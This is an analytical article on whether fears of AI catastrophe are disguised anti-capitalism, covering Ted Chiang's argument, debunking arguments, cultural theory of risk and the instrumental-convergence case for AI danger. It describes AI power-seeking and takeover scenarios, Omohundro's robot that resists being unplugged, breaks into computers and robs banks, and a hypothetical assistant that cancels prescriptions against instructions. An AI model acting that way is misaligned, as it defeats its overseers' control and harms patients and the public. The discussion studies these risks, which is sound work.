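# Politics, Markets and the Perception of AI Risk

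## The dispute and the terms it uses

AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes serious harm. The harms people worry about range from lost jobs and fraud to the loss of human control over AI systems or human extinction. Catastrophic AI risk means the risk of the last two. People who disagree about the size of the risk often attribute each other's views to politics. Some critics of capitalism hold that people who fear AI really fear the economic system that builds it. Some defenders of markets hold that fear of AI, especially of AI systems gathering money and power, is really a dislike of markets or rich people expressed in technical terms.

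The best-known version of the first view comes from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who told the podcast host Ezra Klein in 2021 that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". Ward (2026) put the line at the head of *What you hate about AI is the capitalism*, an essay about profit and labor. But critics of capitalism do not all make the same argument. In Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), the sociologist Nick Couldry discussed the warnings of two people who had resigned from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic over fears for humanity's survival, and wrote that their fears "were not hype". Couldry argues that capitalism produces the danger, while Chiang uses capitalism to explain the fear. A reader can accept Couldry's claim and still think that AI may well kill everyone.

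The opposing view, which can be called the proxy claim, is that worry about AI systems acquiring resources stands in for dislike of markets or of wealth. *Doomerism is Driving the Left Toward Socialism* (2026), a post on the conservative American blog Hot Air, makes a broad version of this claim. It treats gloom about technology, dislike of billionaires and sympathy for socialism as one impulse rooted in anxiety. Its evidence is thin. The post cites a Gallup poll in which 56 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans strongly opposed a data center near their homes, but majorities of every party group in the same poll were opposed. People can also object to a data center next door without having any view about what an AI system would do with great wealth.

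Nobody seems to have published a detailed defense of the narrower claim, about AI systems and resources. The economist Robin Hanson comes close in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), which defends "lawful capitalism" as the most likely setting for AI. But Hanson attributes the fear to prejudice against minds made of metal and to fear of change, and does not mention hostility to wealth. The proxy claim is therefore better treated as a hypothesis than as the doctrine of a school of thought.

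### Three questions that run together

What causes people to worry about AI? Is the worry true? Who gains when somebody voices it?

Surveys and experiments can answer the question of what causes people to worry about AI. Talking Points Memo's *AI, ‘Populism’ and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* treats as an open question how much of the public's opposition to AI comes from "anti-oligarchic sentiment", the feeling that a handful of very rich people are making everyone's decisions. Whether the worry is correct depends on how AI systems behave, what they can do and what holds them in check, so polls can't settle it. Who gains from the worry is a separate question. A locksmith who warns the street about burglars will sell more locks, but may still be sincere and right about the burglars.

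Dawson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of AI?*, an essay for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, shows how easily a writer shifts from one question to another. Dawson begins with a former Anthropic employee's warning that everyone could die soon, then raises the suspicion that AI executives who ask for regulation want red tape to keep out small competitors. Dawson spends the rest of the essay arguing that AI benefits ordinary people as well as the rich, citing figures on how many students and workers use chatbots. That may be right, and it is a fair reply to someone who thinks AI serves only billionaires, but it doesn't address the opening warning, since a product can be useful to millions of people and also get out of control.

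The question of truth includes a further distinction between dangers that come from the technology and dangers that come from the institutions around it. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) class an AI system's tendency to mix up facts as a technological problem, but they think gaps in old political and economic systems have more influence on how companies develop and use AI. This is a claim about where harm comes from, not about anyone's motives.

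### Debunking arguments

An explanation of why people believe something becomes a debunking argument when someone uses it as a reason to trust the belief less. In *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, Egeland (2022) gives such arguments two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that a person believes something for a certain reason. The second is that the reason is bad, that other evidence defeats it, or that the person has not properly based the belief on it. The conclusion is that the person's belief is unjustified.

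The conclusion is about whether the believer has good grounds. Freud argued that people believe in God because they wish there were one. If he was right, those people lack good grounds for their belief, but God may still exist. Inferring that a belief is false from how people came to hold it is the genetic fallacy. Similarly, somebody who fears AI purely out of loathing for billionaires has no good grounds for the fear, though good grounds may exist. Egeland's form is also hard for a debunker to satisfy, because the "reason" in it has to cover everything that moves the person to believe. Showing that a worried engineer dislikes billionaires is not enough if the engineer also has an argument.

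Not every accidental cause counts against a belief, either. A child of flat-earthers would probably grow up thinking the earth is flat, and Egeland points out that this gives the rest of us no reason to doubt that it is round. A cause does count against a belief if it would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Anyone who learns that their belief came from the pill should stop relying on the belief and look up the battle, even though Napoleon did lose.

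A little probability shows how much such a discovery takes away. Bayes' rule for an outsider who hears that somebody is worried is

odds of danger after hearing = odds before × P(worry if danger is real) / P(worry if it is not).

Suppose the outsider starts by putting the chance of danger at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. If the worrier would worry with probability 0.8 when the danger is real and 0.2 when it is not, the odds rise fourfold to 4 to 9, or about 31 percent. If hatred of large companies would make this person worry with probability 0.8 in either case, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the outsider stays at 10 percent. Discovering this bias means the worry no longer counts as evidence, but it does not push the chance of danger below where the other evidence had put it. The same calculation applies to a lover of markets who would have called AI safe whatever the facts,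 though people who debunk tend to apply it only to their opponents.

The test is too strict if it requires that a person would drop a belief in every world where it is false. Egeland borrows a case from the philosopher Roger White in which jurors have fingerprints, witnesses and DNA evidence against a defendant. They would believe in the defendant's guilt even if a conspiracy had planted all the evidence, but they are still justified. A fairer test is whether a worried person would calm down if AI systems turned out, in some ordinary way, to be easy to control.

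Hanson's debunking argument is that people who fear AI are "othering" it, that is, treating it as a hostile outsider because it is different. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lays out this argument in three steps and identifies its weak point. The first step is that worried people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill people, topple governments and take property, and more likely to have values that would leave the future nearly worthless. The second is that neither expectation is correct. The third is that the extra fear is therefore mere partiality toward one's own group. The argument depends on the second step, which is a claim about AI. If that step is false, the extra fear has an ordinary explanation and there is no need to attribute it to prejudice. The proxy claim has the same structure, because its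 diagnosis of motive is needed only if the stated reasons for the worry are bad.

### Resource acquisition and instrumental convergence

Those stated reasons begin with two terms. Resource acquisition is an AI system's gathering of money, computing power, energy, property or influence as a means to its goals. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, including resources and staying in operation. For example, an AI system with the goal of proving theorems and another with the goal of breeding better wheat would both get further with more computers and money, and neither would make progress after somebody switched it off. The usefulness of these means does not by itself make either system dangerous. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith observes that the classic analyses rely heavily on the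 assumption that an AI could take over the world very easily and by many routes. Without that assumption, the AI's choice about whether to try becomes much more complicated. The full argument has more steps, and whether it also condemns corporations is a separate question. But the thesis itself contains no judgment on wealth, so somebody who thinks every human fortune is well deserved can accept it.

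### The cultural theory of risk

The stated reasons leave out wealth, but that does not tell us what motivates the people who give them. Research on such motives goes back to *Risk and Culture* (1982), in which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people notice the dangers that suit their idea of a good society and overlook others. They sorted societies, and the values that go with them, along two dimensions. "Group" runs from individualism, where people fend for themselves, to solidarity, where they depend on one another. "Grid" runs from hierarchy, where sex, descent, age or office decides who gets what, to equality, where such things don't bar anyone from any role.

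In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan predicts how each position shapes what people fear. He expects individualists to dismiss environmental and technological dangers, because admitting them leads to restrictions on commerce. He expects hierarchists to dismiss them too, because such warnings imply that the people in charge are incompetent. Egalitarians with a strong sense of solidarity would, he predicts, readily believe that industry is dangerous, because they already blame commerce and industry for unjust inequality.

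The theory does not give a single prediction for AI. The proxy claim looks like a special case of it, with AI as the industry. But an AI system out of human control would also upset rank and authority, so one could as easily predict that hierarchists would panic first. Because the theory can fit either result for a new danger, its predictions need to be fixed in advance.

Cultural cognition is Kahan's version of the theory, which adds psychological mechanisms and measures values differently. The earlier scales, by Wildavsky's student Karl Dake, measured each worldview separately, so one person could score as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian. Later researchers also often found that answers within a scale were inconsistent with one another. One of Dake's egalitarian items asks whether "big institutions and technological growth" get in the way of sharing and brotherhood. Anyone who agrees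 is already criticizing technology, so a correlation between that scale and fear of technology is partly built in.

Kahan uses one continuous scale per dimension. The individualism scale includes an item on whether free markets supply people's needs better than government programs, and the hierarchy and equality scale includes one on whether society would be better off with a more equal distribution of wealth. This matters for the proxy claim because "dislike of markets or of wealth" covers two attitudes that Kahan measures separately, and a survey about only one of them could miss the other.

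Critics of the theory object that the measured effects are often small and that most of the evidence is correlational. *Individualism-Collectivism and Risk Perception Around the World* draws on a poll of 150,000 people in 142 countries about everyday risks. People in more individualistic countries saw less risk, even after the researchers accounted for personal experience of harm. But countries differ in many ways besides individualism. To separate inherited culture from the country people live in, the researchers also looked at first- and second-generation immigrants, and found a similar but weaker pattern.

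Lord (2018), in *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions*, tried to test whether worldviews shape people's fears. In a representative British survey of 1,533 people, scores on new worldview scales broadly predicted fears in the expected directions. Lord then ran an experiment with 594 people, reminding some of them of death and giving them material meant to make them more egalitarian. Neither their worldview scores nor their perceptions of risk differed from the control group's. Because the treatment did not detectably change worldviews, the experiment could not show whether they shape fears.

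### Four predictions of the proxy claim

The proxy claim can be tested if it implies things that a plain worry about losing control would not. It makes four predictions.

1. *Opponents of markets worry more about AI than supporters of markets who hold the same factual beliefs.* The factual beliefs here are about what AI systems can do and how easily people can control them. There is a catch, because if cultural cognition is right, values shape factual beliefs as well, and a survey that compares only people who agree on the facts may hide part of the effect it is looking for. Individual exceptions exist. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* is by an economist with a Chicago doctorate and a free-market textbook, who has come to think that markets are probably steering toward a superintelligence that kills everyone. One such person cannot refute a claim about averages, but dislike of markets is evidently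 not necessary for the fear.

2. *People who worry about AI object equally to large human fortunes and large firms.* Somebody who dreads a rich AI and is relaxed about rich humans counts against the proxy claim. Somebody who objects to both tells us less, because a general distrust of unchecked power would produce the same pair of answers.

3. *The worry disappears if the AI gets rich lawfully.* This follows if the objection is to ill-gotten gains. A person afraid of losing control would go on worrying, since an honest fortune buys as much power as a stolen one. Hanson reports that many critics would find it unacceptable for AIs to displace humans at the center of civilization even if the AIs had earned their position fairly. That tells against this form of the proxy claim. It does not touch a cruder form, on which people hate all great wealth however its owner came by it, and for that form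 the comparison with human fortunes is the better test.

4. *The worry changes when economic views change.* To check this, researchers have to follow the same people over time or shift their economic views in an experiment, and Lord's attempt with worldviews suggests how hard the shifting is. The order of events matters too. The headline on Hot Air has doomerism driving the left toward socialism, which puts the fear first and the economics second. The proxy claim needs it the other way round, and a single survey, which catches both attitudes at one moment, cannot tell the two apart.

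## Ted Chiang's claim that fears of AI are fears of capitalism

Chiang had been making a version of this argument for more than three years when he spoke to Klein. In December 2017 BuzzFeed News ran his essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, which is built around an example from Elon Musk. Musk had imagined an AI system whose job is to pick strawberries and which redesigns itself to pick more and more of them. Eventually the best way to maximize output is to destroy civilization and turn the earth's whole surface into strawberry fields. People die as a side effect, not as a goal of the system.

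Chiang wrote that most people find this absurd, but many technologists take it seriously, perhaps because their own companies already behave this way. In his account, startups try to grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and gain a monopoly, and they treat the damage as somebody else's problem. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings.

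Chiang then borrowed the psychological term "insight", meaning recognition of one's own condition, as when a person with a mental illness knows they are ill. The strawberry-picking AI can outwit humanity but never considers whether its project is a good idea. Chiang argued that corporations lack insight too. The people who run them presumably have it, but capitalism does not reward them for using it. He concluded that Silicon Valley had unconsciously made "a devil in their own image". He thought the fears were probably sincere, but that this did not make the threat real. He worried instead about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, and wanted companies to rethink how they practice capitalism without abandoning it.

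According to Olsen's University of Notre Dame notice, *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang was asked in the 2021 interview whether people should fear superintelligent AI that replicates itself. He answered that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about "how capitalism will use technology against us". His 2017 BuzzFeed essay was about rich technologists who saw their own conduct in the machine, whereas this answer is about "us", the people technology is used against. A billionaire who fears a more ruthless competitor and a clerk who fears the boss's new software may both be afraid of capitalism in some sense, but their fears need different explanations.

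By 2023 Chiang's argument no longer featured a rogue machine. Pennington (2023), a journalist's account of Chiang's New Yorker essay *Will AI Become the New McKinsey?*, describes his metaphor of AI as a management consultancy, a faceless body in the service of capital. *Ted Chiang*, a TIME profile from the same year, summarizes the economic argument that AI threatens to widen inequality, weaken workers and strengthen a technological oligarchy unless the structure of the economy changes. A consultancy poses a different kind of danger from a strawberry-picking AI because it does what its client pays for.

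Chiang's claim combines three claims, and each needs its own test. The psychological claim is that people who fear AI are projecting onto machines what they know from business. The structural claim is that a firm and an imagined superintelligence are the same kind of thing, because each maximizes one quantity and ignores everything else. The practical claim is that the harm comes from who owns AI and what they want from it.

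### The psychological claim

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, on the blog Slate Star Codex. He is reluctant to diagnose projection (attributing one's own traits to somebody else to avoid facing them) even in patients, unless he knows them very well. He describes amateurs who hear a patient say that her husband hates their children, and who suggest that she may hate the children herself and find it more comfortable to blame him. They offer this interpretation instead of finding out about the husband, who turns out to be abusing the children.

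His main objection is to reasoning by resemblance, which he thinks can produce a plausible story about anything. By that reasoning, he says, superstar physicists such as Einstein imagined stars that suck in everything around them because such physicists help science departments suck up the money that should go to the humanities, and Watson and Crick imagined a molecule made of two intertwined strands because they worked closely as a pair. But black holes and the double helix are both real. A likeness between a theorist and a theory is about as easy to find when the theory is true as when it is false, so it is no evidence either way.

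Alexander also disputes the history, pointing out that the worry did not begin in Silicon Valley. He credits the original theory to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology tycoons did. *Public Computing Intellectuals in the Age of AI Crisis* (2024) notes that Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of automation at MIT, had already insisted in a 1950 best-seller that humans must keep control of a technology whose logic tends to remove that control. Wiener lived under capitalism, but so did most people who have written about computers, and not all of them were worried.

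The history shows that Silicon Valley did not invent the idea of dangerous AI, but it leaves open a weaker version of the claim, that philosophers invented the idea and Silicon Valley took to it because it felt familiar. Alexander responds to this version with a comparison to Hollywood. Celebrities speak out about global warming, and some awful things have gone on in Hollywood, but nobody concludes that global warming is a projection of Hollywood's guilty conscience. The weaker version could still be true as psychology, but the comparison shows that it would tell us nothing about the danger.

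If Chiang's projection theory is true, the most aggressive businesspeople should be the most frightened of AI. Mark Zuckerberg, whom Chiang discusses in his own essay, is a counterexample. Chiang considers the theory that technology giants spread fear of AI to distract the public from their trade in personal data, but drops it because Zuckerberg, who would have had the best reason to do so, was "pretty complacent about AI". Yet Zuckerberg ran the company whose motto had been "Move fast and break things", which Chiang calls a possible blueprint for a civilization-destroying AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also fits the projection theory poorly. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) contrasts his view of AI as an engine of growth that must be set free with the fear of extinction at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Two men are a tiny sample, though Chiang names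 only two billionaires who do fear AI, Elon Musk and Bill Gates.

Some people in the industry were aware of the connection between fears of AI and fears of capitalism. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, recall that the founders of both companies feared that unrestrained corporate development, particularly by firms like Google and Meta, would take AI in a harmful or even catastrophic direction. People who say openly that they distrust corporations with a dangerous technology fear both the corporations and the technology, and are not disguising one fear as the other.

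People who are projecting can also have relevant expertise. A retired card cheat who suspects every dealer of cheating is projecting, but also knows better than most people what a marked deck looks like. Similarly, someone who has built a company that would do anything to succeed may have learned something about systems that pursue a single goal.

In *Why We Fear AI* (2025), the linguist and cognitive scientist Hagen Blix and the computer scientist Ingeborg Glimmer use the 2021 version of Chiang's claim as a new basis for the psychological one. They quote his line and draw a conclusion that he had not. If the fear is about capitalism using technology against people, then Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and a unionized dock worker cannot be afraid of the same thing, since Schmidt is likely to be one of the people using it. They also consider the cynical explanation that talk of doom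 is marketing, but find it incomplete because it does not explain why the stories grip people with nothing to sell. Their own explanation is based on class. They suggest that workers may see an AI uprising as a story about tools they made coming back as an alien power, while others may see it as a story about revolution.

This resolves the mismatch between the billionaire and the clerk, but if the same nightmare means alienation in one person and revolution in another, it is hard to think of a frightened person the theory would not fit, and Alexander's complaint about resemblances applies again. Reviewing the book from the left in *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, Villarreal (2025) objects that it relies too heavily on well-worn academic ideas to allow a broader discussion. The mechanism in the book's first chapter, *Capital, Will, and Artificial Intelligence*, is more promising. Blix and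 Glimmer argue that people guess at the future from experience, and that the only technology they have met with anything like a will of its own is technology run for profit. So when people imagine a machine with a will, they give it that one. Blix and Glimmer present this as a suspicion, but somebody could test it, because it seems to imply that people who grew up under central planning would imagine a rogue machine differently.

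More recently, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) made a similar psychological claim in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*. They describe much of the alarm about AI as a moral panic, in which the public blames a scapegoat instead of the systemic problems that make people anxious. They define a moral panic as outrage that far exceeds the objective harm. Applying that definition requires knowing the size of the harm, so calling the fear of losing control a panic assumes what is in dispute. Their evidence from protests against AI is more useful. Posters there show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. These crowds clearly have several fears at once, so testing Chiang's claim that "most" fears are about capitalism would require counting how common each fear is.

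### The structural claim

Others had compared corporations to rogue AI before Chiang did. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* suggested in 2013 that the pursuit of profit had long been closely, but not perfectly, aligned with human welfare, and that the two might now be diverging. The blog Omniorthogonal made a similar argument that year, and in a later post its writer was dismayed that Alexander had listed it among the stock replies to worry about AI.

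That later post makes a more careful version of Chiang's argument. It describes AI and capitalism as cousins, both forms of "systematized instrumental rationality", the organized search for the best means to a given end. People create both for human purposes, but both can develop system-level goals that no individual chose. Both run on rules, laws for capitalism and code for AI, and are always at risk of breaking out of them. The post takes worry about AI seriously, concluding that the two will pose similar dangers because they share an ancestor, and that anyone who wants to contain AI must deal with the companies that build it. The blogger adds a caveat Chiang could have used, that earlier AI researchers were often more interested in modeling human thought than in pursuing goals, and that the narrower picture of AI as goal pursuit is fairly recent.

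Alexander also accepts the likeness, calling it a good point, and generalizes it. Evolution optimizes for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for getting elected, regardless of what else people value. The people who make up Facebook know that its users enjoy friendships away from the screen, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander had explored a similar idea before Chiang's essay appeared. *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines an economy that automates first its workers and then its corporations, and goes on like a strategy game in which players mine resources to build weapons to conquer territory with more resources. He admitted that he had probably gone too far.

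He rejects Chiang's inference, arguing that if real corporations do damage by maximizing one thing, that is a reason to expect trouble from other powerful maximizers. He compares Chiang to someone who notices that a fusion power plant would closely resemble a star, declares that stars are the real fusion plants, and concludes that nobody will ever build a fusion plant.

Some of Alexander's readers thought this unfair. A commenter called komponisto argued that the essay is about capitalism and only uses the billionaires' fear of AI to show what is wrong with capitalism, in which case it contains no argument that AI is safe. That is a fair description of most of the essay, and Alexander overstates things when he says that Chiang takes the analogy to prove the fears absurd. But Chiang also writes that the fears need not reflect a real threat and that the progress of 2017 did not worry him. He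 therefore does dismiss the danger, but he does not base that on the analogy, so he needs some other reason.

One of the essay's two arguments is that superintelligence is such a vague idea that it could take almost any form, such as a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems nobody can understand. This is a poor example, because instrumental convergence applies to theorem provers too. Another of Alexander's commenters observed that if a superintelligence could take any form, one would need some reason to think most of those forms were safe.

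Chiang also says that a superintelligent AI should have the insight to realize that covering the planet with strawberry fields is in nobody's interest, including its own. But his account of corporations shows how a system can contain insight and still not act on it. Managers can see what they are doing and carry on because nothing rewards them for stopping. By the same reasoning, a machine could understand that people would hate the strawberry fields and have no motive to care. If his structural claim is right, it makes the strawberry picker more believable.

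Blix and Glimmer explain in *Capital, Will, and Artificial Intelligence* why the managers carry on. A chief executive who makes less than the expected profit loses the job to someone who will make it, and a company whose profit rate falls loses market share. In that sense, they write, the will to profit belongs to somebody and to nobody. They read the best-known story like Musk's, in which an AI turns the earth into paper clips, as a story about capital that people mistake for one about intelligence. It may well be a good story about capital, but that doesn't settle whether a machine with a badly chosen goal would behave that way, a question that would also arise for a state laboratory. How well each premise of the case for AI danger fits a corporation is also a separate question.

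Chiang did later argue against the danger on technical grounds. Olsen reports that Chiang's 2021 New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, attacks the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which programs design ever better versions of themselves. If Chiang is right, a step in Musk's story fails, because the strawberry picker gets its power by redesigning itself. That argument depends on facts about software, not on capitalism. It also covers only one route to disaster, since a system that engineers have made very capable in the ordinary way could act against instructions without rewriting itself.

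### The practical claim

Alexander's reply offers no argument against the practical claim, which is the part of Chiang's position that has lasted best. Sanders and Schneier quote Chiang's line in their August 2026 essay and take it to mean that the problem is who controls the technology and how they could use it against everybody else.

They illustrate the point with an AI assistant for a doctor. Suppose five doctors at a practice each see 20 patients a day, and the assistant takes over a large part of their work. The managers could keep all five doctors and let them spend the saved hours listening to the same 20 patients and explaining things properly. Or they could give one doctor all 100 patients and fire the other four. The software is the same in both cases, so whether the practice gets better or worse must depend on the managers' incentives, and the market pushes them toward one of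 the two choices. The technology still determines which choices they have. They could fire four of the five doctors only if the assistant were very good, since saving each doctor half an hour a day would not be enough.

Blix explains in an interview why the push may be hard to notice from inside a firm (Mak, *Why We Fear AI w/ Hagen Blix*). Take a metalworker who earns $30 an hour and makes one part in that time. A machine that doubles the worker's speed cuts the labor cost of a part to $15. So does a machine that takes over the difficult cutting and lets the firm pay an unskilled wage of $15 for the same hour. Blix calls the second case deskilling, by which he means a loss of bargaining power, since the worker may still know exactly how to cut metal. The two machines look identical on the balance sheet but are very different for the worker. Blix thinks artists recognized early on that generative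 AI was a deskilling machine.

The examples of the doctor and the metalworker show how ownership could decide whether AI deskills workers. They do not measure how often it does, so they do not prove that deskilling is AI's main effect. The reasoning is still sound, and it does not depend on anyone's hidden motives. Sanders and Schneier add an existing case, Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built on public computers, using licensed data and hydroelectric power. Its developers had different incentives from an American company's and built a different product.

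### A system that disobeys its owner

The doctor's assistant does whatever the managers decide. Suppose instead that the managers are kind, keep all five doctors, and tell the assistant to reduce missed follow-up appointments but never to change a prescription without a doctor's signature. The assistant finds that patients on fewer drugs need fewer follow-ups, and it begins canceling prescriptions. Where does that belong in the sorting?

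Sanders and Schneier do not directly discuss a case in which an AI assistant ignores its instructions and prescriptions disappear. But they count how well AI systems stay within their guardrails as a technical matter on which the large developers have made progress, along with mixing up facts and falling for stupid tricks. An assistant that ignores its instructions has left its guardrails, so its failure counts as technical. Their method gives the same result. In the original example, they keep the software fixed and vary the managers' incentives, and the outcome changes. Here, the prescriptions still disappear if a charity or a health ministry replaces the managers.

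This limits the practical claim. "Who owns it?" is the right question about a tool that obeys its owner, because the owner's wishes then determine what it does. Those wishes matter less as a system becomes less obedient. The consultancy metaphor has the same limit, since a consultancy that ignored all its clients would not be serving capital or anyone else.

Incentives can still contribute to technical faults during development. Sanders and Schneier list flattery among the technological problems, but they also say that developers choose to train models that please users, so this fault has a commercial cause. Disobedience could also have a commercial cause if a company rushes out an assistant without testing it enough. Schneier and Sanders think that the market has already co-opted the two laboratories whose founders promised to be more careful than the rest. Better incentives might therefore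 make a disobedient system less likely, but developers would still need to know how to build an obedient one.

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI got onto the internet to examine data held by Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Luccioni and LaCroix object to calling such agents "rogue" because the word presents a company's security failure as a quirk of the machine's behavior and lets the company escape the ordinary law of product safety and corporate responsibility. They are right that OpenAI should answer for its agents, but a court could hold the company fully liable without anybody learning why the agents did it or how to prevent it next time.

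The last reader to comment on Schneier's blog raises a different objection, that some capabilities are dangerous no matter who has them. The reader's main example is cheap hacking, which becomes available to everyone through open models, which Sanders and Schneier count as a success for China. Schneier's argument surprised the reader because he had praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about extinction from AI. Misuse of this kind does not fit the sorting well either, because the AI works as instructed and the harm comes from its user, who need not be a company or want a profit.

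The sorting matters most for choosing remedies. Sanders and Schneier want companies to pay for the energy and environmental damage behind AI. They also want higher and better distributed taxes on profits, strict antitrust enforcement, and a legal duty to people other than majority shareholders. These measures would directly affect whether the practice fires its four doctors, but would do little about the canceled prescriptions. Government screening of the most advanced models is more relevant to the prescriptions, though the essay criticizes that proposal for overlooking the larger social problems.

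## Whether the argument for AI danger also condemns corporations

Musk's story about the strawberry picker, which Chiang turned against corporations, depends on several premises. Corporations may satisfy only some of them.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro published an early version of the argument for AI danger in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm because of its "drives", meaning tendencies, such as protecting itself, that it will act on unless something counteracts them. His later post *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. With no other goal to weigh against winning, the robot has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, to break into computers for processing power, and to rob banks for money to spend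 on chess books and tutors.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) divided the reasoning into two theses, instrumental convergence and orthogonality. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The argument for AI danger combines these two theses with a claim about ability.

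1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that differ from what people want.
3. Gathering resources will help with almost any such goal, so the systems will do it, at people's expense if necessary.
4. The systems will be so much more capable than people that people cannot stop them.
5. A future under the control of such systems will be very bad for people, and may have no people in it.

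### Where money enters the argument

Only the premise about resources mentions anything like wealth, and Bostrom describes resources mainly as space, time, matter and energy. He observes that people accumulate far more wealth than they need, largely for status, mates, friends and influence. The machine he worries about has none of these motives, but he thinks it would still not stop at a modest amount, because it could always put extra resources into faster computers, backups and defenses. Even a system that wanted exactly 32 paper clips could keep using resources to check its count.

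Omohundro's list of ways to take resources from others begins with trade and ends with murder. His idea of a rational agent, which acts to get the most of whatever it values, comes from economics, and free-market economists use it routinely. Carlsmith's longer version of the argument does involve markets, since one premise is that people will have strong incentives to build powerful AI systems that act on their own. An admirer of markets should find that premise easier to accept than most people do, because it is only the claim that somebody will make a valuable thing. Carlsmith does express disapproval in the premise about a bad outcome, but of people losing control of their future rather than of corporations.

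Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the premise about resources into mathematical form. They divide the universe into regions and give an agent a total score that adds up its scores for each region:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the state of region i. The agent is indifferent to a region if its score there is the same whatever happens. If its plan leaves such a region alone, it could add a step there that yields more resources than it uses, such as building solar panels. This step takes nothing away from the rest of the plan, so it can't lower the total score, and the extra resources may raise the score elsewhere. An agent indifferent to the region where people live therefore has no reason to spare it and often has a reason to use it. In this model, the agent trades only while it gains more from trade than from taking things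 by force.

A pro-market economist could make much the same argument about a factory beside a river that nobody owns. If dumping waste is free and the factory's owners don't care about the fish, the factory will dump its waste in the river. Property rights and liability help because they make it more expensive to take a resource than to buy it.

### Grace's objection

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, objects that the argument for existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) may prove too much, because it also applies to corporations. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) rewrote the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". She found that it still described real problems with corporations, but people do not generally think those problems will end humanity. If the premises are true of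 corporations and the conclusion is false, the argument must be missing something.

Grace anticipates the answer that corporations consist of people, or are not smart or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She replies that the argument about AI would then need to include those conditions, and somebody would have to show that AI systems will meet them. She thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone concludes that disaster is overwhelmingly likely. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) later restated the case for AI risk more briefly, and AI Impacts still lists the corporation objection beside it.

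Others have made the same substitution and drawn a different conclusion. Common Dreams' *AI Has Already Taken Over. It's Called the Corporation* (2017) agrees with the futurists about runaway machines and concludes that humanity has already created one. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, observes in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* that people who accept the comparison then diverge "mostly along political lines". Some want much tighter control of corporations. Others reply that corporations have made people far richer with fairly minor side effects, so a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not be a great worry. If Miles is right, people's opinion of corporations determines what they infer about AI, so ideology can shape beliefs about AI risk through the analogy rather than through the argument's premises.

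The substitution gives mixed results when applied to each premise.

| Premise with "corporation" substituted | Result |
|---|---|
| People build corporations that pursue goals. | True in a loose sense |
| Some corporations have goals that differ from what people want. | True, within limits |
| Gathering resources helps with almost any such goal, so corporations do it, at people's expense if necessary. | Often true, but rarely at any cost |
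| Corporations are so much more capable than people that people cannot stop them. | False so far |
| A future under the control of corporations will be very bad for people. | Doubtful |

Miles thinks it is useful to treat a corporation as an agent, much as economists treat a person as someone who maximizes money, but he calls both simplifications. Grace distinguishes more precisely between tending to bring about an outcome and taking every opportunity to do so. She imagines AI systems that try to make Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting as a manager would, and that never consider manipulating everybody's brains. Real corporations also don't take every opportunity, partly because the people inside them disagree. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives the example of an executive who passes up a profit for the company out of fear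 of personal legal liability.

The people a corporation depends on limit how far its goals can depart from human ones. Arbital concedes that tobacco companies have behaved like psychopaths toward the outside world. But even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to being turned into paper clips, and it needs staff and living customers. A future run by corporations could be miserable for many people, but a corporation without employees, customers or shareholders would be strange. An AI system with its own factories and power stations might need none of them.

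**Resources.** Corporations gather money and influence, and some do it ruthlessly. But if a company could gain by assassinating a rival's chief executive, Arbital points out, the people who took the greatest legal risks would not receive all the benefits. The plotters would go to prison, while the shareholders would get much of the gain. A single AI system would both take the risk and receive the benefit. Bostrom himself also says that agents facing others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to gather ever more resources, and nearly every corporation is in that position.

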